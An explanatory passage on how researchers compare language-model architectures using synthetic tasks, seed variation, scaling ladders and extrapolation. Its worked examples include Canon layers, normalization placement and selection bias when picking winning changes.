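A synthetic task uses generated data in which every example requires one skill that is rare in web text, such as two-step reasoning. The researcher trains small models on this data from scratch and compares how well each design learns the skill. The researcher can generate as many examples as needed and adjust their difficulty until some designs succeed and others fail. The gaps can be very large. Allen-Zhu gives the example of 90% against 5%, compared with differences of about 2 points between designs after ordinary pretraining.

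### Five tasks

Allen-Zhu set four criteria for choosing tasks. A task should need many layers of computation, which rules out copying and simple recall because shallow models can do both. The model should answer without writing out intermediate steps, since those would break a hard problem into easy ones. Test problems should be no longer than the training passages, because success on longer ones depends heavily on the random seed. The skill should be useful in practice, which rules out tasks a model could leave to other software, such as adding ten-digit numbers.

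| Task | Skill | What the model has to do | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Following a chain of links | Find the item a given number of steps along a shuffled chain | 375 items and 8 steps, or 125 items with long names and 16 steps |
| Brevo | Tracking many dependencies at once | List everything that one item depends on, in a valid order | 110 items |
| Capo | Storing facts | Recall details of invented people after seeing each biography 100 times | 2 million biographies |
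| Mano | Calculating with stored facts | Work out a nested sum and give the remainder after division by 23 | 16 operations |
| Lano | Grammatical structure | Write sentences that obey an invented grammar, having seen only examples | Sentences of up to 1,000 tokens |

In Brevo, if cake depends on batter and batter depends on flour, the correct answer for cake is flour, then batter. A short Mano problem is (7 × 9) + (5 − 11) modulo 23. The sum is 57, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23, so the answer is 11. The model has to learn the arithmetic tables during training and then combine them without writing out intermediate steps. Lano is difficult because its sentences use only three symbols, and a model often needs the whole sentence to work out which grammar rule a symbol belongs to. Allen-Zhu scores Capo in bits of knowledge stored per parameter and the other tasks mainly by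 accuracy.

### A Depo problem worked by hand

A Depo problem describes a closed loop of items, each linked to the next. Take six items in the order A → D → F → B → E → C → A. The model sees the links in random order:

B→E, A→D, C→A, F→B, D→F, E→C

Suppose the question asks for the item four steps after D. The links go from D to F, F to B, B to E and E to C, so the answer is C. These links are scattered through the list, and the model has to follow all four before it writes the first token of its answer.

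Training problems have between 3 and N items, with small loops more common, and up to ten questions each. Every question asks for a random number of steps from 1 to K. The easy questions matter because models learn to follow one step first, then two, then three. Depo comes in two versions:

- Depo1 has names of one or two tokens, with N set to 225, 300 or 375 and K to 8.
- Depo2 has names of five to seven tokens, with N set to 75, 100 or 125 and K to 16.

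For designs that cannot manage this, Allen-Zhu lowers K to 4. The training loss counts only the answers. Training on the largest version of Depo1 takes 112,500 updates on batches of 128 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 29 billion tokens in total.

The test uses new loops of the maximum size, with problems of K steps and K/2 steps. Small loops would make poor test problems because, for example, eight steps around a loop of three items end in the same place as two steps.

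### How the tasks led to Canon layers

Canon layers grew out of earlier work on invented grammars, in which models that averaged recent tokens did nearly as well as a Transformer with modern position encoding. Canon layers combine recent tokens using learned weights instead of a plain average. In a test that required copying 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer needed at least 128 values to represent each token. Adding a Canon layer reduced this to 16, the same number that a two-layer Transformer needed.

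Allen-Zhu then compared the designs on all five tasks, using models with 8 or 12 layers and fewer than 100 million parameters (Capo used a wider range of sizes):

| Task | Gain from adding Canon layers to a Transformer | Transformers and linear models, all with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | 2 to 4 times as many steps | Transformers follow 2 to 4 times as many steps |
| Brevo | About 30% more items | GDN level or slightly ahead, Mamba2 behind |
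| Capo | 10–15% more knowledge | Linear models store about 40% more |
| Mano | About 30% more operations | Roughly level, with GLA behind |
| Lano | Grammars about twice as hard, by his estimate | Transformers with position encoding ahead |

On Depo1, a plain Transformer scored near zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. Canon layers also let the original GLA handle four steps instead of one, and brought it close to GDN on most tasks, although it had at most two thirds of GDN's memory per layer.

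GLA was the weakest design before Allen-Zhu added Canon layers, but that ranking was partly unfair because the original GLA lacked the short convolution that Mamba2 and GDN already had. Designs therefore need to be matched as carefully on synthetic tasks as on benchmarks.

Allen-Zhu attributes most of the gain on Depo to faster learning. In some of his runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions equally quickly and differed only on longer chains. He expects that a plain Transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. A design that fails these tasks therefore learns the skill slowly, but may still be able to learn it.

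He attributes the linear models' weakness on Depo to errors in storing and retrieving links, which build up over several steps. The models had ample memory, as on the birth-year test, but struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two steps. Accumulated errors are probably only part of the explanation. If each step failed independently 2% of the time, a model would answer 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the 16-step questions correctly. Unless errors are much more frequent than that, the linear models must also be slower to learn the longer chains.

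### Cost, learning rates and seeds

Allen-Zhu reports that one run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours on an H100, the predecessor of the H200. At the hourly rate used earlier, a run costs roughly $25 to $320, compared with $1,700 at academic scale.

The full procedure takes 48 runs for one design on one version of Depo, because it covers three difficulty levels, four model sizes and four learning rates. Those runs could take up to 6,100 GPU-hours, as much as nine runs at academic scale. Synthetic tasks therefore save compute only if a few runs are enough to show the difference between designs.

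Allen-Zhu used the same seed for every design. He reported the best of four learning rates on Depo, Brevo and Lano, and the best of two on Capo. He used a second seed only on Mano, for a total of eight runs per setting. Even so, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones on Mano, which he attributed to the random timing of each new stage of learning.

Such timing can make synthetic scores very noisy. Suppose a design masters eight-step questions at some point between 80% and 120% of the planned training length, depending on the seed. Some runs will score near 100% and others near zero, so an 80-point gap between single runs of two designs is weaker evidence of a real difference than its size suggests. Reporting only the best run hides this variation. If each run has a 30% chance of learning the skill in time, the best of four will have learned it 76% of the time.

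If one design wins in all twelve combinations of size and difficulty, luck is an unlikely explanation, though the shared seed means the results are not fully independent.

### Mechanistic architecture design

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tested whether scores on a different set of synthetic tasks predict how well designs learn ordinary text. They call their method mechanistic architecture design, or MAD. It has six tasks:

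- recalling the value that appeared with a given key earlier in the sequence;
- the same task with keys and values that span several tokens;
- the same task with irrelevant tokens between the pairs;
- copying selected tokens in order while ignoring the rest;
- compressing a sequence into one token from which the model can rebuild it;
- memorizing pairs that stay the same throughout training.

The models have only two blocks and train in minutes. The team averaged each score over several levels of difficulty and tried a range of learning rates and weight decays for every design. It also set the total memory size to 4,096 values for every design with a fixed-size memory. Among 21 designs, hybrids that alternated different kinds of layer beat uniform designs by an average of 8.1% in accuracy.

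To check the scores, Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared each design's MAD score with the lowest perplexity that design could reach for a given amount of compute. They started with Hyena, the gated convolution with weak recall, and improved it in four steps. Versions with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget. A similar check on Mamba gave the same result, but it compared only the original with one hybrid, so there was an even chance of getting that result by luck.

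The correlation was noisier between families of designs, where most researchers would want to use it. Poli and colleagues suspect that unsuitable hyperparameters caused some of the noise. The memorization task had no predictive value, probably because nearly all the designs scored about the same on it.

The ranking on text also changed when the models read single bytes instead of words and pieces of words. The Transformer then did worse than every alternative, including some it had been competitive with. A single MAD score cannot predict both rankings, so a researcher has to check the prediction on text in the form the final model will read.

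Most of the MAD tasks would fail Allen-Zhu's first criterion, because shallow models can solve them. Scores on these tasks still predicted perplexity within one family of architectures. This makes sense if recall accounts for most of the difference in loss between Transformers and gated convolutions, as *Zoology* found. Shallow tasks may be enough to predict loss, but they give little information about how well a model handles long chains of reasoning.

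### Tasks chosen by the designer

Allen-Zhu both proposed Canon layers and chose the tasks on which they do well. Depo in particular might favour them, because each link is a pair of neighbouring names and Canon layers mix neighbouring tokens.

He replies that a link in Depo2 spans 10 to 14 tokens, while a Canon layer reaches back only three. But the four Canon layers in one block can together carry information back 12 tokens, so this doesn't settle the question. His stronger evidence is that Canon layers in the first block gave only a small part of the gain. They should have given most of it if the main benefit were joining neighbouring names.

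A better safeguard is to test a design on tasks chosen by someone other than its developers. Allen-Zhu did this with mimetic initialization, a way of setting Mamba2's starting weights that other researchers had developed to improve recall and performance on long passages. It had no measurable benefit on his tasks and often lowered the scores. Running Canon layers on the MAD tasks would be a similar test.

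### From generated examples to web text

Every Depo example trains the model to follow links, but web text seldom requires following long chains of them. A design that learns this skill quickly from Depo might therefore never learn it from occasional examples. Comparing models trained on a trillion tokens of web text can't show whether this happens, because nearly all of them guess on two-step questions. Allen-Zhu argues that future training data will contain more reasoning and that his tasks show which designs will benefit. A researcher could test this argument without much compute by mixing a small share of Depo problems into web text and checking whether the same design still performs best.

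The advantage of linear models on Capo also depends on how often the models see each biography. It appears at 100 exposures, but differences between designs shrink at 1,000. The advantage is therefore better evidence about rare facts than about common ones.

Some large effects on synthetic tasks have not appeared in ordinary pretraining. Removing GDN's built-in convolution ruined its scores on the synthetic tasks Mano and Lano, but hardly changed its results in academic-scale pretraining. Allen-Zhu thinks academic-scale experiments are too insensitive to show the damage, but the convolution may instead matter little for web text. His larger runs don't show which explanation is right, because all the linear models in them kept the convolution.

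Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the synthetic tasks and compares them with results from models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Five held in these models, including the finding that Canon layers improve Transformers. The evidence for a sixth comes from runs he does not report. He could not test the seventh, that linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly, because no design learned such retrieval reliably.

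This is a good record, but several of the findings concern the same Canon layers, so they are not independent successes. The list also omits the claim that Canon layers never harm a linear model. That claim failed for Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with Canon layers throughout the second half of training. The synthetic tasks were also much better at predicting which design would win than at predicting the margin. A two- to fourfold gain on Depo corresponded to only about one point on the benchmark average.

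### Independent tests of Canon layers

Allen-Zhu ran both the synthetic experiments and the larger ones, so tests by other people are especially valuable. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, part of the documentation for a software project, describes a test on models with 4 million parameters that learned from simple children's stories:

| Canon layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.301 |
| Before attention (A) | 1.264 |
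| Inside attention (B) | 1.215 |
| A and B | 1.260 |
| Before attention and before the feed-forward layer (A and C) | 1.242 |
| Inside attention and inside the feed-forward layer (B and D) | 1.256 |
| All four positions | 1.226 |

Every version with Canon layers beat the plain Transformer. Position B alone did best, although Allen-Zhu had found that gains add up across the four positions.

Forgather gives one result for each version and no measure of noise. If the loss varies between seeds by about 0.008, as it did in the 300-million-parameter models described earlier, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.011. The benefit of all four layers, 0.075, would then be far larger than the noise, but the lead of B alone over all four, 0.011, could be due to chance. The gap of 0.045 between B alone and A with B would be significant, which is some evidence against the claim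 that the gains add up. However, all the versions used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Using all four positions also cut training speed by 22%, so the versions trained on the same amount of text but not for the same time.

A later test, Forgather's *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)*, used a model of about 162 million parameters with Canon layers only before attention, no position encoding, and added normalization of the queries and keys. Its loss of 2.678 was the worst in its group, about 0.06 above the best plain Transformer. It was also slower than the plain Transformer, whereas a similar version in the smaller experiment had been slightly worse but 11% faster. According to Forgather, the learning rates had been chosen for the plain Transformer, and the new version needs its own search. The test also changed three things at once, so it does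 not show that Canon layers fail at this size.

Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, use short convolutions in positions similar to some of Allen-Zhu's. This suggests that the idea is practical, but it does not show how much it helps. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, would like to see controlled experiments that isolate the effect of Inkling's convolutions.

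The outside evidence supports the claim that Canon layers can lower the loss of a very small Transformer, but none of it tests the prediction about longer chains of reasoning.

### Building a task

A researcher can build and check a synthetic task as follows:

1. Name the skill that the new design should improve and write a generator for problems that need it. Add a second task for a skill that the change might damage.
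2. Include easy problems in the training data, such as one-step questions, so that models can work up to the hard ones.
3. Look for shortcuts. Try simple rules on the test problems, such as always giving the last item in the list, and change the generator if any of them scores well above guessing.
4. Set the difficulty using only the baseline. A score between about 20% and 80% leaves room for the new design to do better or worse.
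5. Check that the task separates two designs with a known difference, such as GLA with and without its short convolution. Then compare two groups of runs of the same design, which should show no consistent gap.
6. Match and tune the designs as for any other comparison, then train at least five new seeds of each.
7. Publish every run's score during training as well as at the end, and count how many runs learned the skill. If all five runs of one design learn it and none of the other's do, the p-value is 0.008.

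### Stating the prediction before the larger runs

Before starting the larger runs, the researcher should write down what the synthetic result implies for ordinary pretraining. The prediction should specify a model size, an amount of training text, a test and a minimum difference. For a new linear model that remembers more links, it might read: "At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the new design will score at least 10 points higher on birth years with 500 unrelated tokens."

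The predicted minimum gap should be larger than the smallest difference that the planned runs can detect. If the minimum is 10 points, for example, the prediction succeeds when the 95% interval for the measured gap lies entirely above 10 and fails when it lies entirely below. An interval that includes 10 leaves the prediction unresolved. Predicting where the new design will bring no gain is also useful, because a task that always leads to a prediction of improvement cannot help the researcher choose between designs.

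Marin, an open language-model project, announced an expected loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion parameters (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower, which is good for the model but is still an error in the forecast. A predicted range would have shown whether the error was larger than expected.

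## Checking whether a small-scale result holds at larger scale

A small-scale result can fail to hold in larger runs because the measured gap was only noise, or because the advantage was real but exists only in small models. More seeds reduce the risk from noise, but they don't show whether a real advantage holds in larger models.

### A real gap can reverse

In an invented example, the losses of two designs depend on N, the number of parameters in hundreds of millions:

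loss of A = 2.00 + 1.00 × N^(−0.20)

loss of B = 2.00 + 1.04 × N^(−0.25)

| Parameters | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.000 | 3.040 | A by 0.040 |
| 200 million | 2.871 | 2.875 | A by 0.004 |
| 400 million | 2.758 | 2.735 | B by 0.022 |
| 1 billion | 2.631 | 2.585 | B by 0.046 |
| 10 billion | 2.398 | 2.329 | B by 0.069 |

If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.008 nats between seeds, five runs of each design at 100 million parameters give a standard error of 0.005 for A's lead. The lead is eight times that, so it is clearly real at that size. Running a hundred more seeds would make the researcher more certain of this lead, but A would still be the wrong choice for any model above about 220 million parameters.

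The gap at the larger size is the sum of two quantities:

gap at the larger size = gap at the smaller size + change in the gap between the sizes

Wang and Kanamori point out that measuring small models more precisely does not show how a result will change at larger scale. When they varied the number of passes over a limited supply of Wikipedia text, the better choice reversed within a narrow range of model sizes. With 35 million parameters, 36 passes gave a lower average loss than 24, but with 80 million, 24 passes were better by 0.139 nats, several times the run-to-run noise in their small models.

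To estimate how the gap changes with size, the researcher has to train at a second size. In the invented example, training five seeds of each design at 400 million parameters would turn A's lead of 0.040 into a deficit of 0.022. If the gap changed by the same amount with the next fourfold increase in size, B would lead by 0.085 at 1.6 billion parameters, with a standard error of 0.011. The example's formulas give B a lead of 0.054, so this straight-line forecast is too large but correct about which design is ahead.

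### Canon layers at a trillion tokens

At academic scale, Allen-Zhu's experiments did not resolve whether adding Canon layers improves a Transformer, because the gain was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. He then trained 16 larger Transformers, eight plain Llama models and eight with Canon layers (LlamaCanon), covering four combinations of size and training length with two learning rates each. The 16 runs took about 310,000 GPU-hours, which cost roughly $775,000 at the hourly rates used earlier.

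The table gives the better of the two learning rates for each score:

| Parameters and tokens | Llama, average of 13 benchmarks | LlamaCanon, average of 13 benchmarks | Gain on the average | Gain on MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 32.0% |
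| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 27.7% |

LlamaCanon scored higher than Llama in all eight comparisons in which both models used the same learning rate. In each of the four settings, its worse run scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the better Llama run.

For comparison, doubling the training text of the smallest Llama from one to two trillion tokens left its benchmark average unchanged at 57.7. The longer runs used a different batch size and partly different learning rates, so this is only a rough guide to the value of extra text. But it suggests that a gain of about one point on this average is hard to get from more text alone.

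### Reading whole training curves

The final scores alone are weak evidence. MMLU accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, more than the final gain of 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters, so stopping training a little earlier or later could have changed the result. On ARC-Challenge, the two designs' curves crossed repeatedly, and Allen-Zhu had to average five neighbouring checkpoints to tell the designs apart.

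He therefore compared the designs throughout training and calculated how much text Canon layers save:

tokens saved = 1 − (tokens LlamaCanon needs to reach Llama's final accuracy) / (tokens Llama trained on)

At 8 billion parameters, LlamaCanon reached Llama's final MMLU accuracy after about 723 billion of the one trillion tokens, 27.7% fewer. The comparison used the better of the two learning rates at every checkpoint.

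This measure is easier to compare across model sizes than a gain in points, because gaining a point of accuracy takes more text at some stages of training than at others. But it depends on when a noisy curve first reaches a fixed level. Noise can lift a checkpoint to that level before the underlying trend gets there, which exaggerates the saving. Llama's final score is also noisy, so the target can be too low by chance.

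Allen-Zhu checked both problems by smoothing the curves and by moving the target up or down by one point. At 8 billion parameters, the estimate stayed between 25.5% and 33.9%. At 1.3 billion parameters, it was much less stable. Moving the target produced estimates from 20.6% to 46.0% for the one-trillion-token runs, and smoothing lowered the estimate for the two-trillion-token runs from 36.7% to as little as 21.1%.

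The learning-rate schedule probably makes the estimates too low. When LlamaCanon reached the target at 8 billion parameters, its learning rate was still almost a fifth of its peak. A run planned to end at that point would have finished lowering the learning rate, which usually improves the score.

When a new architecture slows each training step, training time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens. The first implementation of Canon layers made each step about 13% slower, so using 30% fewer tokens cut training time by about 20%. A newer implementation adds only 2.1 to 3.3% to the time per step, measured on a different model with 4 billion parameters. With that slowdown, the same reduction in tokens would cut training time by about 28%.

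Comparing whole curves reduces the effect of checkpoint noise, but not of the seed or the choice of questions.

### How strong the Canon evidence is

The eight comparisons are not independent, because Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of the seed. Within each setting, all four runs had the same seed and the same text in the same order. If the comparisons were independent, the probability that one of two equally good designs would win all eight would be 2/2⁸, or 0.008.

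The p-value depends on how independently runs at the two learning rates vary. If changing the learning rate gives as independent a run as changing the seed, both LlamaCanon runs would beat both Llama runs by chance in one setting out of six. The probability of either design doing this in all four settings is then 2 × (1/6)⁴, or 0.0015. If the same random variation affects both learning rates, there are only four independent comparisons and the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The actual p-value is probably between these two.

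Other measures make luck a less likely explanation. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, one of the steadier scores in the eight-seed experiment, fell by 3 to 4% in every setting. LlamaCanon also scored better on all six summary measures in all four settings, but these 24 comparisons are not independent because they come from the same 16 models.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from Canon layers alone, because LlamaCanon also changes the position encoding. Llama uses rotary position encoding, which marks the order of tokens by rotating the vectors that attention compares. LlamaCanon applies it to only a quarter of the values in each vector. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu had found that Canon layers worked better with this reduced encoding than with the full version. A developer who adopts both changes does not need to know which one helped, but a researcher would need runs with each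 change alone to credit the Canon layers. The linear models are some evidence that local mixing helps by itself, since they have no explicit position encoding and GLA5 still improved at every size.

The larger runs also used different training text. The academic-scale runs used FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama, two filtered web collections. The larger runs used at least ten times as many tokens from Nemotron-CC, which also includes text rewritten by language models. Allen-Zhu says he cannot tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter runs passed 100 billion tokens before reaching a trillion, so his published curves allow a rough check. If LlamaCanon already led clearly at that point, the better text would be the more likely explanation.

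Allen-Zhu concludes that the earlier experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the gain. The gain may instead have been smaller at 100 billion tokens and grown with training. More seeds at academic scale could test this. If the 13-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, six runs of each design would have almost a 90% chance of detecting a one-point gain. The 12 runs would cost about $20,000.

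It is also unclear whether the gain will last in larger models. The token savings at one trillion tokens were 25.5%, 32.0% and 27.7% from the smallest model to the largest. These figures show no decline, but the estimate for the smallest model is too uncertain to rule one out. The recipe also changed with size, for example because the two smaller models normalize queries and keys and the largest does not. For GLA5, the saving from Canon layers did shrink, from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion.

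The Canon case shows that a design can be useful even when its small-scale result is unresolved, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Few researchers pay for a trillion-token test of a design that showed no gain at academic scale, so nobody knows how many such designs would fail that test.

### Testing the explanation as well as the gain

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* retests a training method, rather than an architecture, at larger scale. Earlier studies had found that a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences helps language models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on less than 2 billion tokens. In the new study, the gain averaged across four mixtures of training text was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion.

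In longer runs on one of the mixtures, the gain was 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion. Larger models could benefit less, or the difference could come from shorter training, since the 7-billion-parameter runs stopped at about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller models, and their largest gain came at the end. The warmed-up model was ahead at all 14 points where the study compared scores in its longer runs. These points come from only three pairs of models, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent comparisons would be.

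The test did not support earlier researchers' explanation that the brackets taught models something about grammar. The gain on BLiMP, the grammar test, exceeded its variation between checkpoints in only one of 12 combinations of size and text, while the gain on the benchmark average did so in ten. In all 12, the warmed-up models were better at repeating a list from earlier in the passage. A warm-up without grammar, based on a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, helped almost as much as the brackets.

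What a researcher expects at larger sizes depends on why the warm-up helped. If it mainly taught grammar, it would probably become redundant in large models, which learn grammar well from ordinary text. If it improved retrieval, it may remain useful at larger sizes.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested whether experiments on small models could show where to apply normalization in a Transformer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running representation of every token, which normalization keeps in a stable range. The original 2017 Transformer normalized the running representation after each addition (post-norm). Most later models normalize only the copy that enters each block's attention or feed-forward layer (pre-norm).

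*SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the trade-off between pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm leaves a direct path through the network, so the training signal reaches the early layers intact. But the running representation keeps growing, and later layers contribute relatively little to it. Post-norm controls that growth and gives each layer more influence, but the repeated rescaling can make the training signal vanish or explode in deep models.

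Lourie and colleagues trained 1,535 models with randomly chosen settings:

| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 |

These runs took about 2.4 times the computation of one run at academic scale. The team fitted a scaling law to the best losses at the two smaller sizes and checked its predictions at 134 million parameters. They also asked four diagnostic questions:

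1. **Was the search thorough enough?** Near the best settings, loss should rise like the sides of a bowl, with some random noise. The best results of a random search then follow a known distribution. Pre-norm results matched it readily, while for post-norm only a smaller group of the very best runs did.
2. **Does tuning get easier as models grow?** It clearly did for pre-norm. Many post-norm runs stayed clustered around a poor loss at every size.
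3. **Do models with equal loss have equal benchmark scores?** They did on the six short tests described earlier.
4. **Does the scaling law predict the largest models?** It did so very well for pre-norm and moderately well for post-norm, which would probably have benefited from more tuning.

The law has the form

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. What happened beyond them depended on E. When the team fitted a separate E for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm. When both designs had the same E, pre-norm stayed ahead and its lead grew. The two versions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the experiment cannot show which is right.

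Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the law was most reliable. The choice was sensible, but the study is a weak test of their method because they already knew which design most developers had chosen. A better test would be to use the method on an open question and announce the answer before anyone trains the larger models.

Post-norm may also have been at a disadvantage at 134 million parameters, the largest size. Because it is harder to tune, it had four times as many runs as pre-norm at the smaller sizes, but only the same number at the largest. If the search missed post-norm's best settings there, post-norm would appear to scale worse than it does.

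Where to put normalization is not fully settled either. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the open model families Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use a third arrangement called Peri-LN. In *SpanNorm* (2026), Peri-LN and two mixtures of pre-norm and post-norm beat plain pre-norm at 5 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. One of the mixtures, HybridNorm, had broken down at 3 billion parameters in the study by Zhao and colleagues, so its success seems to depend on the training recipe.

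In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed the path that carries the running representation in a post-norm model. Their design beat pre-norm at every depth they tested, from 64 to 1,024 layers. Lourie and colleagues used ordinary post-norm and trained models with at most 48 layers, so their result does not apply to this design.

### Why extrapolation magnifies small errors

If E were known, a researcher could subtract it from each loss and plot the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of model size. The points would lie close to a straight line, and the prediction for a larger model would be a weighted sum of the measurements. Lourie and colleagues give the weights for K measured sizes:

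weight of size j = 1/K + (u\* − ū)(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(uₖ − ū)²

Here uⱼ is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms and u\* is the logarithm of the target size.

With four equally spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A 1% error in the largest model's result therefore shifts the prediction by about 1%, while an error in the second-smallest model's result has no effect. If the sizes double from 4 to 34 million parameters and the target is 1 billion, the weights become −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. Independent 1% errors in the four measurements produce an error of about 3% in the prediction and about 4% in the gap between two designs. These percentages apply to the part of the loss above E.

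In practice E is unknown, which makes long extrapolations less reliable still. Two invented curves show why, with n as the number of parameters divided by 4.2 million:

first curve = 2.0 + 2.0 × n^(−0.200)

second curve = 1.8 + 2.2 × n^(−0.175)

| Parameters | First curve | Second curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.000 | 4.000 | 0.000 |
| 34 million | 3.320 | 3.329 | 0.009 |
| 134 million | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
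| 1.1 billion | 2.660 | 2.634 | −0.026 |
| 8.6 billion | 2.435 | 2.379 | −0.056 |

At the three smaller sizes, the curves differ by no more than about the usual noise between seeds, so an experiment could easily support either. A rival design certain to reach a loss of 2.40 at 8.6 billion parameters would beat the first curve but lose to the second. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the measurements but gave very different values of E.

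Some long extrapolations succeed. Marin Community's *About Delphi* describes open models released with the article "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". But forecasting the loss of one recipe is easier than choosing between two similar ones. A forecast within 1% of a loss of 2.4 nats is accurate enough for planning a training run, but it can still be off by 0.024 nats, which is as large as many gaps between architectures.

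Researchers should leave the largest size they can train out of the fit and use it to test the prediction. It is also safer to predict which architecture will do better one or two doublings ahead than to predict how large the gap will be at a hundred times the size.

### Ways to spend the same budget

The table compares ways to use the compute of a single billion-parameter training run on each of two designs. It assumes that the training text grows in proportion to the model and that the standard deviation between seeds, s, is the same at every size.

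| Runs of each design | Standard error of the gap | Size to which the estimate applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run at 1 billion parameters | 1.41s | 1 billion |
| 64 runs at 134 million | 0.18s | 134 million |
| 8 runs at each of 34, 67, 134 and 268 million | 0.82s | 1 billion, if the gap changes by a constant amount with each doubling |

The ladder of sizes in the last row uses two thirds of the budget, which leaves enough for about 340 tuning runs of each design at 34 million parameters. The ladder's estimate for 1 billion parameters is more precise than the direct comparison, but only if the trend is steady. In the invented example at the start of this section, the gap changed more slowly as the models grew, so extending a straight line would have exaggerated B's lead.

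Lourie and colleagues also calculate how to divide tuning runs among the sizes in a ladder to predict the result at the next size as accurately as possible. If each size takes four times as much compute per run as the one before, the largest should get about three times as much total compute as the second-largest, but about 20% fewer runs. They have not yet tested this plan in an experiment.

Running more seeds is the best use of extra compute when the planned model is about the size of the tested ones, or when the gap at the small size is still unresolved and the researcher needs to know whether it exists. Testing more model sizes rarely helps while the gap is unresolved, because the change in the gap from one size to another is more uncertain than the gap at either size.

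A ladder is best when small models already show a clear gap and the question is whether it will last at larger sizes. It works well with loss, which has little noise and changes measurably at every size. The ladder should vary whatever the design might depend on, such as the number of layers for a change to normalization. Training length also matters, because a ladder with only short runs could miss a gain that appears late in training. Lourie and colleagues trained on 32 tokens per parameter, while the smallest models in the larger Canon experiments had about 770. Extending a run tenfold takes ten times the compute, whereas making both the model and its text ten times larger takes a hundred times as much.

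Training one large model of each design is worthwhile when small models cannot show the effect at all, for example because they score near chance on the skill in question or because the design fails only in large or deep models, as HybridNorm did. Such a pair is also a useful final check after a ladder has predicted a clear lead. With one run of each design, the smallest detectable difference is about 4s even if s is known, so a pair can confirm a large gain in loss but usually not a one-point gain on a noisy benchmark.

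## Making a decision when the result is unresolved

A researcher may tune both designs, train as many seeds as the budget allows and still get a 95% interval for the difference in scores that includes zero. The project still has to choose a design. Picking the higher-scoring one does little harm in a single comparison between two designs that need the same compute, but the harm adds up over many comparisons.

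### When the higher score wins

Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes to a baseline, none of which has any effect, and trains each version once. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest. The probability that at least one change beats the baseline is therefore 20/21, or 95%, and the best change scores on average 1.9 standard deviations above the baseline.

Researchers often test changes one after another and keep each one that beats the best score so far. If 20 changes tested this way are all useless, 2.6 of them are kept on average, and the best recorded score is 1.9 standard deviations above the design's true average. A new change that improves the design by one standard deviation would then have only about a 20% chance of beating that score. Retraining the current design before each comparison raises the chance to 76%, but half of the useless changes are then kept too. If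 each of those ten slows training by 1%, the final design trains about 10% slower and performs no better.

Researchers can also adopt harmful changes. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a change that lowers the true score by half a point still scores higher in 36% of single-run comparisons. Requiring a statistically significant gain prevents most of these mistakes, but the gains that pass the test tend to be overestimates. When a design is truly half a point better, a comparison with one run each is significant in only about 6% of experiments. In those experiments, the measured gap is on average nearly seven times the true one, and the worse design scores higher in about one in six.

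AI agents that revise their own instructions make the same mistake. In *PACE* (2026), agents that kept every higher-scoring change accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, but 72–100% of these were not improvements under a stricter check. Agents that kept a change only if it passed a statistical test accepted fewer than one per run. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their instructions and judged every version on the same set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on new questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

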